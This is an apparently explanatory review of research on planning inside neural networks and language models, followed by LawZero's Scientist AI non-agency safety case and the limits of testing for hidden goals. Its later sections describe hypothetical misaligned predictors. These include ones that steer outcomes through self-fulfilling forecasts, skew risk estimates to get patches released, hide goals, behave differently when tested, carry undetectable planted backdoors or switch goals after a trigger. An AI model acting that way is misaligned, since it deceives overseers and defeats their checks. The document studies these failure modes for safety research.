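The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser agent in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, with a search and an explicit objective of its own. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the claim about the objective is more debatable. The network has channels that mark the targets, and routes grow from them, but the aim of putting boxes on targets need not be represented as a separate score, because it is built into which squares start a route and which block one. Researchers could test the claim further by changing only the target channels, so that they mark an empty square, and checking whether the network pushes a box there. If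 it did, they would have located something that works as a changeable goal rather than just a fixed habit of connecting boxes to targets.

### AI agents given the same question

Human researchers had to do a lot of guesswork about what to look for to make all these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could reach Bush and colleagues' results by themselves. Chung had also worked on the original study. They gave six agents, based on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they could run experiments and read one another's papers but had no internet access.

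Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. They did best at finding the right things to probe for and less well at explaining how plans develop or changing those plans to alter behaviour. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The original paper came out in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. But two other systems built on the same families of models recovered only 6% to 19%, which suggests that recall of the paper was not enough. According to Du and Chung, these two systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which hindered their later attempts to study and change the network's plans.

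## Language models that choose later words in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that in many poems, the model picks a rhyming word to end the second line before it starts the line, then writes toward that word. They had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

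Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's activations with simpler features, much as Lin and colleagues later did for a chess network. Features for the sound of "it" were active at the end of the first line. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these sound features had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

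The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line dropped "like a" as well as "rabbit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. When they injected a feature for "green", the model tended to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

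In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. Some of the new lines led up to their endings well. After a first line about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines hardly led up to the injected word, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model improvised or the method missed its plans. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, so later studies have used open models.

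### Why reading a future word is not enough

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard, counting a model as planning a paragraph if a decoder can recover information about it from the model's activations before the model writes it. From the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break, the best decoder produced text on a related subject 76% of the time, compared with 4% for text generated without those activations. The decoded text was about as similar overall to the real paragraph as a continuation generated from the real paragraph's first five tokens. Outlines of whole documents were harder to decode, apart from their general subject.

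Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders have the usual weaknesses of probes. Hanna and Ameisen raise a more basic objection in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). A probe can easily predict the future output of a model that always outputs the same word or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but neither task requires planning.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models to guess the heights of 60 random people, and tried to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, however, they improved as the list grew, until the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's. Yan and colleagues conclude that models follow their plans more closely as their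 own text accumulates. But repetition may explain the improvement instead, because the models always chose the most probable next token, which often makes language models repeat themselves, and a repeating list would be just as predictable.

Hanna and Ameisen also directly tested a claim by Dong and colleagues, who had used probes to predict features of a model's later output, such as which animal it would introduce in a story, and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen trained similar probes, which worked well on some models. They then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a story that led to a different animal. In every model, the animal from that other story appeared less than 10% of the time. The sentences also showed no sign of preparation for a particular animal, since descriptions such as "small, curious" for a fox could fit many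 others.

### Two stricter definitions

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require a feature to meet two conditions. First, it must encode a future word, which they check by using the logit lens to see whether that word is among those the feature promotes most. Second, it must influence what comes before that word. When they subtract the feature at an earlier position, the next word must change, at least one word between it and the future word must change, and the future word must disappear.

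Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature affects the future word only immediately before the model writes it. They answer "can't say" if the word already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

Hanna and Ameisen also require two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word. In their example sentence, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

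Haiku's line about the rabbit meets both definitions. Under Nainani and colleagues' definition, the model starts planning when it writes "like", because suppressing the "rabbit" features leaves "His hunger was" unchanged but changes "like" and the words after it, and removes "rabbit". The line meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition because the features cause both the word "rabbit" and the comparison that prepares for it.

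Other sentences can meet one definition but not the other. Nainani and colleagues require the earlier words to change but don't require them to suit the planned word, so an intervention that only disrupts a sentence can look as if it removed a plan. Hanna and Ameisen's main example is a model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant". No words come between the two, so the example can't literally meet Nainani and colleagues' condition about intermediate words, although they say their criteria work at this distance.

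### Planned and improvised programs

Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the model combined the rhyme with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". A model can therefore write an acceptable couplet without planning it in this sense.

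They then took 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. (Instruction tuning is further training to follow requests.) They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave the other 36 neither label.

In one example, the model had to write Python code that sorted a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because Python counts from 0. A feature promoting "1" was active 11 tokens before the model wrote that number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule.

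Another example is less convincing. The task was to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. Activations at a word can depend only on that word and earlier ones, and "find" comes before the prompt says what to find, so the feature can't have held a plan for this formula. Suppressing it probably changed the program in some other way, which is the kind of false positive that the definition allows.

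The base version of the model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 problems in the improvised group but only 7 of the 13 in the planned group. In the tetrahedral problem, it also had features promoting a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing those features gave the right one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The evidence is limited because the sample is small and the planned problems may be harder.

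### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", the model has to anticipate the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

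A similar task required a choice between "is" and "are" before a number. The smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", while the two largest models chose the correct verb. On a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model correctly chose "la" more than about 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features.

In the English sentences, the models often had features for the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen the article correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had chosen incorrectly, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but boosting random features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", possibly because the models produce "a" by default and use the planned noun only to switch to "an".

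The noun's features might have promoted "an" directly, through an association between the two words. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing only these planning features and freezing all the others. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of the usual effect passes through intermediate features, including some that promote "an".

Base models did slightly better than instruction-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the model predicts the noun. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

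### A disagreement about rhyme

The Qwen-3 models seldom planned their couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. To test this, the researchers deleted the last word of the original and altered lines and had the model complete both while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It chose that rhyme about equally often for each.

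Hanna and Ameisen traced how the larger models find rhymes in couplets. These models write most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect an approaching line ending make attention heads retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, features for a particular word were active a little earlier. For example, features for "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, even the largest model wrote a coherent phrase leading to the word only 10% of the time.

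Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a much stronger conclusion from 23 open models, including some from the Qwen-3 family. They call planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion weights. Their steering method is simpler. They average a model's activations over lines that end in one rhyme, such as "pain", subtract the average over lines that end in another, such as "sick", and add the difference at a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

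This result doesn't show whether the model plans the rhyme or retrieves it at the end of the second line. Steering at the last word of the first line is much like changing that word, so a model that looks the word up only when it needs the rhyme will also respond. Maar and colleagues' second test provides better evidence of planning. They take a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", delete its last word and the whole first line, and let the model complete it. Every model produced the original type of rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the wording of the line must have favoured that rhyme.

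The studies disagree partly because this test detects much weaker preparation. With the first line removed, the model can use only the remaining wording, so even a slight tendency towards one rhyme raises the score. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering still supplies the rhyme, so the wording matters only if it helps more than steering alone. Both results make sense if open models choose words that slightly favour a rhyme but rarely build a whole line around it.

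A similar difference explains the results for the articles "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards a different answer at the end of a question shifted its use of "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether models chose the right article without steering. A small model can respond to steering and still usually choose the wrong article, and Hanna and Ameisen found planning features even in models that did poorly. It is therefore reasonable to call planning universal only in the sense that a later word has some influence, since small models do not plan reliably.

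### Decodable plans and plans in use

In Haiku, the planned words were stored at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same arrangement in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished information that a probe can decode from information that drives the output.

Linear probes predicted the rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest models, they did this much better than probes on activations at the start of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The larger models therefore store information about the rhyme at the line break.

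To see whether the models use it, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to that rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
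| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which together reproduced about 90% of the effect of patching the line break at the best single layer. Maar and colleagues also found strong steering at the line break in this model and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which models have this mechanism, since a 9-billion-weight model has it and a 70-billion-weight model apparently doesn't.

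The other models may still use what they store at the line break, despite their near-zero figures. Patching that position leaves the original rhyme word at the end of the first line, where attention heads can still read it. A better test would block access to that word and check whether the model could still rhyme. The patching results also come from only five pairs of prompts.

Ma and Rui count a position as a planning site if changing it redirects the rhyme, whether or not the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Their positive result therefore shows where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme, but not that the model has chosen a particular word, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

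### Longer plans and alternative routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied how far ahead small GPT-style models plan and whether they represent alternatives. They compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log ( p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) )

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if knowing one code reveals nothing about the other, and is larger the more closely the codes are related.

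The researchers measured the mutual information between the activations from reading a prompt and those from producing each later token. In an artificial language with mostly local grammatical rules, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In a path-finding task, the models read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a route from start to goal. On short routes, the prompt activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which could mean the models work backwards from the goal.

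Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model solved a problem with short routes, its prompt activations contained 6 to 8 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. For long routes, they contained only 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

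Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe this as awareness of alternatives, but they measured correlations and didn't intervene. A model that only tracked which points connect to the goal could produce similar ratios without comparing the two routes. The chess and Sokoban studies provide better evidence about alternatives because the researchers altered one route or move and observed how that affected the other.

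### Planning a word and pursuing an outcome

Haiku plans when it chooses a rhyme in advance, but it plans only its own output. It completes the plan by writing the word, and nothing outside the model can stop it. A language-model agent crossing a grid, by contrast, has to deal with walls and locked doors. MacDermott and colleagues' measure excludes goals like Haiku's, which concern only the system's own actions.

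The "green" experiment also counts against treating the planned word as a goal in a stronger sense. The line was supposed to rhyme, but the model often wrote towards "green" anyway. By contrast, the Sokoban network usually formed a better plan once researchers stopped interfering with it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Haiku had only one short line to recover, but the experiment shows the model carrying out a plan without checking whether it would still produce a rhyme.

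None of these studies connects word planning with outcomes in the world. To do that, researchers would need a task in which a model chooses words for their expected effect, such as persuading a reader. They could then change how readers respond and see whether both the planned phrase and the words leading up to it change.

There may also be no single word that reveals a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and tracing what caused it. They didn't try this because the open models they studied were too weak for complex planning tasks. They found little complex planning in these models. This is mildly reassuring about secret scheming in models of that size, but it is little evidence about the much stronger models that now work as agents.

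### Plans in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Maar and colleagues call a plan written this way explicit, and a plan held only in activations implicit. Because the model can reread a written plan, a researcher who looks only for an implicit plan might find none even if the model is following a detailed written one.

Stricter definitions of planning can exclude plans that a model writes out. A model might write "I will end with rabbit" and then compose the line. If Nainani and colleagues treated that reasoning as part of the prompt, their "can't say" rule would exclude this case because the word would already be in the text. The rule is sensible for finding implicit plans, since the model might only be copying the word, but it removes the clearest examples of explicit ones.

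A model's written reasoning may not reveal the plan it follows. Turpin and others biased models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of implicit planning, in which the model plans the answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it. That is plausible, but the bias could also influence each step separately, without the model representing the final answer in advance. Researchers could test between these explanations by finding a representation of the answer before the reasoning begins, replacing it with that of another answer, and checking whether the reasoning then supports the new answer.

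## The Scientist AI predictor: a claim of non-agency and what could test it

In the chess, Sokoban and rhyming studies, researchers looked for a plan inside a trained network. LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, instead wants to build a highly capable system whose central component has no goals, and to give people good reason to believe that the component has none.

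*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative to general-purpose agents. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on a given day", and returns the probability that the statement is true. Any agency the system needs belongs to separate outer code, the Scaffold. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the Scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor estimates what would follow from them. The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

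Human writing is full of human goals, which a network can pick up by imitation. LawZero therefore rewrites its training text so that an unverified claim becomes a record that a certain person made it. The Predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, rather than continue their sentences. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so for now the claim of non-agency is about a design.

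### What LawZero means by non-agency

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that a system is agentic to the extent that it has affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. The Predictor should have a lot of intelligence and little of the other two. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its training gives one class double weight.

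A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* objects that a network trained to classify chess moves by quality would become an agent as soon as people called its outputs "moves". This is right about the system as a whole. If a program always plays the classifier's top-rated move, the two together will get a high MEG score for winning, whatever anyone calls them. LawZero accepts that a Scaffold can make the whole system agentic. It claims only that the Predictor's own answers don't lean towards any outcome. A move classifier's answers would lean in this way if it overrated moves that prolong the game.

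In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) measured agency by how unlikely random choices are to achieve the same result. If one Go move in 100 is good and a player must make 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, or about 664 bits. MEG would give the same figure, in different units, for a policy that always found the one good move. Bengio infers that predictors able to steer the world this reliably are a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, so training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

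### Swapping equivalent futures

Training starts from random weights, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a broad prior and the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues regard both the starting point and the target as non-agentic, and see the danger in what the network might learn in between.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates that danger with a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, then plays badly to make it happen. A Predictor rewarded when its released forecasts came true would have the same incentive. LawZero therefore bars every part of training from depending on the consequences of releasing an answer, including the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences,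 and what happens after release may become data for a later training run. Researchers dispute whether such training removes the pressure towards agency. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side says that developers merely fit predictors to past observations. The other says that the best-fitting model is likely to pursue goals because goal-pursuing systems are so general.

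In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case by a team under Bengio. The team expresses the absence of a preference as a symmetry called consequence-invariance. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and exchanges only futures that the prior treats as equivalent. A predictor Q is invariant if, for every such swap,

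Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

where y is the statement in question and x is the context. If the prior treats heads and tails alike for a coin that nobody has tossed yet, for example, an invariant predictor has to give heads 50%.

The team proves that the posterior is invariant, because it depends only on the prior and past data, and a swap changes neither. But a useless predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant, and a half-trained network will break the symmetry by making uneven errors. The team therefore imposes the symmetry on the training process, which must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike at each update. The team leaves open exactly how this formal requirement relates to the rule against rewarding consequences.

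### A random walk that forecasts can steer

The team's main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the Predictor forecasts a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor whose goal was to have the marker at 5 could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above, and an accuracy test would not detect this.

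Swapping left and right gives a test that does find something. An invariant predictor's probabilities for a step to the right must add up to 1 at opposite positions, such as 3 and −3, and must be 0.5 at zero. These are the probabilities that three steering predictors would give:

| Position | Steers to 5 | Steers to 0 | Steers to 5 on the right and −5 on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
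| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The predictor that steers to 5 fails, because its answers at 3 and −3 add up to 1.5. An invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at 3 must push it left at −3, away from 5, so it can't steer towards an off-centre target from both sides of the centre.

Bengio's team points out that the predictor that steers to 0 passes the mirror test, since the centre is its own mirror image. The predictor in the last column passes too. It can't favour 5 over −5, but it can keep the marker away from the centre. Other swaps are needed to rule out cases like these. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, which makes all positions equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them. The team acknowledges that the protection depends on how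 many suitable swaps exist, but does not analyse this.

In the real world, suitable swaps may be hard to find. Suppose a tester suspects that a predictor has the goal of getting a particular company a contract. She needs to swap this company's success with a rival's while preserving everything else the prior implies, but real companies differ in many ways. The team presents invariance as a specification for the Predictor and says that it is hard to certify from black-box behaviour.

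The walk also shows why testing the Predictor alone isn't enough. When many forecasts would fulfil themselves, something has to choose among them. In LawZero's design, the Predictor answers questions about what would happen if a given forecast were released, and the Scaffold chooses among the forecasts using written, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the problem of multiple answers therefore arises in the Scaffold. Fornasiere and colleagues add that answering such "what if" questions accurately remains an open problem.

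### The safety bound

The safety case is defined for a specific harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log odds of that event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. A predictor with a harmless goal isn't dangerous in this sense, so the theorem does not bound the chance of producing a goal-directed predictor.

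The theorem groups predictors by their loss, the measure of error that training reduces. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share at any level. For example, with invented figures, if R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

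The proof is short. At each level of loss, the share of predictors that are dangerous is at most R before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C. The share after training is therefore at most C × R at every level, and so is its average over the levels. The team proves this inequality but assumes that C and R are small, giving informal reasons. R should be small because serious harm requires many mistaken risk estimates that fit together, and few of the possible patterns of error meet that condition. C should be small because nothing in training singles out the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental correlation.

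The team illustrates the scale with a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors at a given loss made any particular one of these errors, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, which is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure illustrates the intuition but is not an estimate of R, because the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and the theorem does not.

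The argument also requires the honest posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because many releases that are each acceptable could add up to serious harm. If it is safe and the Predictor converges to it, a simpler result shows that the Predictor's risk becomes acceptable in the limit. That result doesn't require a small C, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable for a network still some way from the posterior, as any real network will be.

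### One goal behind many errors

Errors in a network are not independent if they have a common cause. A predictor with an internal goal of making users dependent on the chatbot could underrate the risk in all 10,000 replies because of that goal. If one predictor in a million at some level of loss had such a goal, R would be at least one in a million. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is vulnerable here because it depends on treating a predictor's answers to astronomically many questions as separate dimensions. A network computes all those answers with the same weights, and a small internal change can shift many of them together. For instance, adding a single direction to Leela's activations changed its chosen move in thousands of chess puzzles.

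Bengio's team calls this possibility an inner optimiser, the learned search that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. The team argues that the loss penalises the errors whatever their cause, because they are departures from the posterior and the design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm. Training never rewards the network for bringing the harm about. The Predictor also has to support its answers with explanations in ordinary language, so an inner optimiser would either show up in those explanations or have to keep up a consistent pattern of errors despite the penalty. The team concedes that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

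This reply gives reasons to think training would penalize a hidden goal and not reward it, but it doesn't show how rare such goals are. A goal that distorts only a narrow class of answers might add very little to the loss. The team notes that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. Whether they do is an empirical question, and LawZero's research page listed no empirical test of consequence-invariance in late November 2026.

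### Evidence that existing tests could supply

The safety case claims that R is small and proposes a test that could refute this. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but failing to find them would not establish it. The safety case also suggests checking C by comparing predictors with equal loss. Researchers would test whether any information available to the training procedure, such as the gradients it uses to adjust the weights, predicts which ones are dangerous. If so, training could favour the dangerous ones by accident.

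Both checks require a way to recognise a dangerous predictor, but the definition refers to the true posterior, which nobody can compute for the real world. In a small artificial world like the random walk, a tester can work out the honest answers and use MEG. Suppose the Predictor may answer only 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If it always answers 0.5, its MEG is zero for every goal about the marker's position. If it steers to 5, its MEG rises by log 3 (about 1.1) for each forecast that pushes the marker towards 5. MEG rises by the same amount per push for a predictor that steers to 0, even though that predictor passes the mirror test. MEG would therefore catch the case that consequence-invariance misses, provided the tester included the right target.

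Kenton and colleagues' causal test needs more adjustment. It checks whether behaviour changes when the effects of that behaviour change. An honest forecaster of share prices *should* change its forecast if it learns that the market will react to it differently, so the test could wrongly flag it as an agent. The tester can avoid this by asking about something already settled. The safety case requires that information about which answer the Scaffold releases affect only the Predictor's estimates about the future, so the tester can check that its estimates about settled questions stay the same when that information changes.

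For example, a tester could ask the Predictor how likely a finished software patch is to contain a flaw. In half the queries, chosen at random, she says that a probability above 10% will block the patch, and in the other half she says that the answer will have no effect. The honest probability is the same in both cases, so if the Predictor consistently gives lower probabilities when a high one would block the patch, its answers are biased towards release. This is probably the most useful of the behavioural tests here because it requires no access to the weights and would work on a full-sized Predictor, although it covers only the consequences that the tester thinks to vary.

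Checking whether a single goal lies behind many of the predictor's errors requires an internal test. A probe alone would be misleading, because a good predictor has to represent the goals and plans of the people it predicts. To forecast a grandmaster's next move, it may need look-ahead much like Leela's. Researchers would therefore have to intervene on its internal representations, as they did with the Sokoban networks. Changing the representation of the grandmaster's plan should change forecasts about that game and little else. If removing one component corrected thousands of underestimated risks on unrelated subjects, that would be strong evidence of a common cause.

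One of LawZero's own findings complicates such experiments. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues masked activations or added noise to them in language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and the models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. A network that detects an intervention may respond to the disturbance itself, so researchers would need to compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size.

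Researchers would also need predictors that are known to have goals, which Xu and Rivera lacked when their classifiers turned out to measure something else. LawZero could make some by deliberately breaking its rule against rewarding predictors for the effects of their forecasts, using small models. If the tests detected the goals in these predictors, researchers could run the same tests on predictors trained on the same data under the rule and compare how often they found goals.

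## Could a test certify that a network has no goals?

If LawZero ran all these tests on a predictor and none found a goal, the predictor could still have one that the tests missed. Whether better tests could rule that out depends on what LawZero wants to certify.

The weakest claim is that a network pursued no goal of a stated kind on the inputs tested. For example, a language model might tidy files on a server 10,000 times without taking an unauthorised step to keep its access. A much stronger claim is that the model wouldn't take such a step on any input. An even stronger claim is that the model has no goals under any reasonable definition and won't gain any when someone builds it into a larger system.

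No test could show that a network has no goals under every reasonable definition, because the definitions conflict. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a frozen policy on its own as an agent, so many networks would pass under their definition without being examined. MEG gives every deterministic policy the top score if the tester treats the policy's own actions as the target. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no measure is objective, there is no objective way to choose between these verdicts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims of general intelligence are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. A claim that a network has no goals needs similar details, including a definition of goals and a list of outcomes.

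No test can certify that a good predictor will never be part of a goal-directed system, because someone can always build it into a program that uses its forecasts to pursue an outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out LawZero's safety case, acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent this. A certificate for a predictor therefore has to come with conditions on how people use it.

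### What 10,000 clean trials show

If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

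A model that fails at the limit of 0.03% would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 10,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, it would fail about 300 times a day. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent. If the tester generated all 10,000 prompts from 50 templates, and the model treats prompts from the same template alike, she has effectively run only 50 trials, and the limit is about 6%.

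The limit applies only to the kinds of input she sampled. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve a notice that the model will lose its access tomorrow, and the model misbehaves on all of them. If her sample contains no such notices, she could see no failures even though the true failure rate is 1%, more than 30 times her limit. Majumdar proves that a property that held before can fail after even a tiny change in the mix of tasks. The failure rate can't rise by more than the share of tasks that changed, but even a small rise matters if a single failure would be disastrous.

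Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). If so, the 0.03% limit describes the model's behaviour in tests and may not apply to its behaviour in use.

A developer can also make hidden behaviour computationally infeasible to detect, in some cases even for someone with full access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Inspecting a finished network therefore can't always replace trust in whoever trained it. The result concerns deliberate hiding, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training hides goals this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also proves a limit on what developers can hide through training labels alone.

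### Why no program can check every program

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly report, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can always be right. This result might seem to rule out certifying a model for all inputs.

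Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Majumdar uses a similar argument to show that no computable procedure can correctly certify general intelligence in every case. The same limit would apply to certifying that a network has no goals, if having no goals were defined purely by behaviour. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because that definition depends on whether a program searches internally, and two programs can behave identically even if only one of them does.

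Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that no procedure can always tell whether a system will keep its goal. They consider a system that starts with one goal, simulates another program one instruction at a time, and permanently switches to a different goal if that program ever stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such systems keep their goals could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for a system that starts without a goal. It could give honest forecasts until the simulated program stops, and then begin to steer events.

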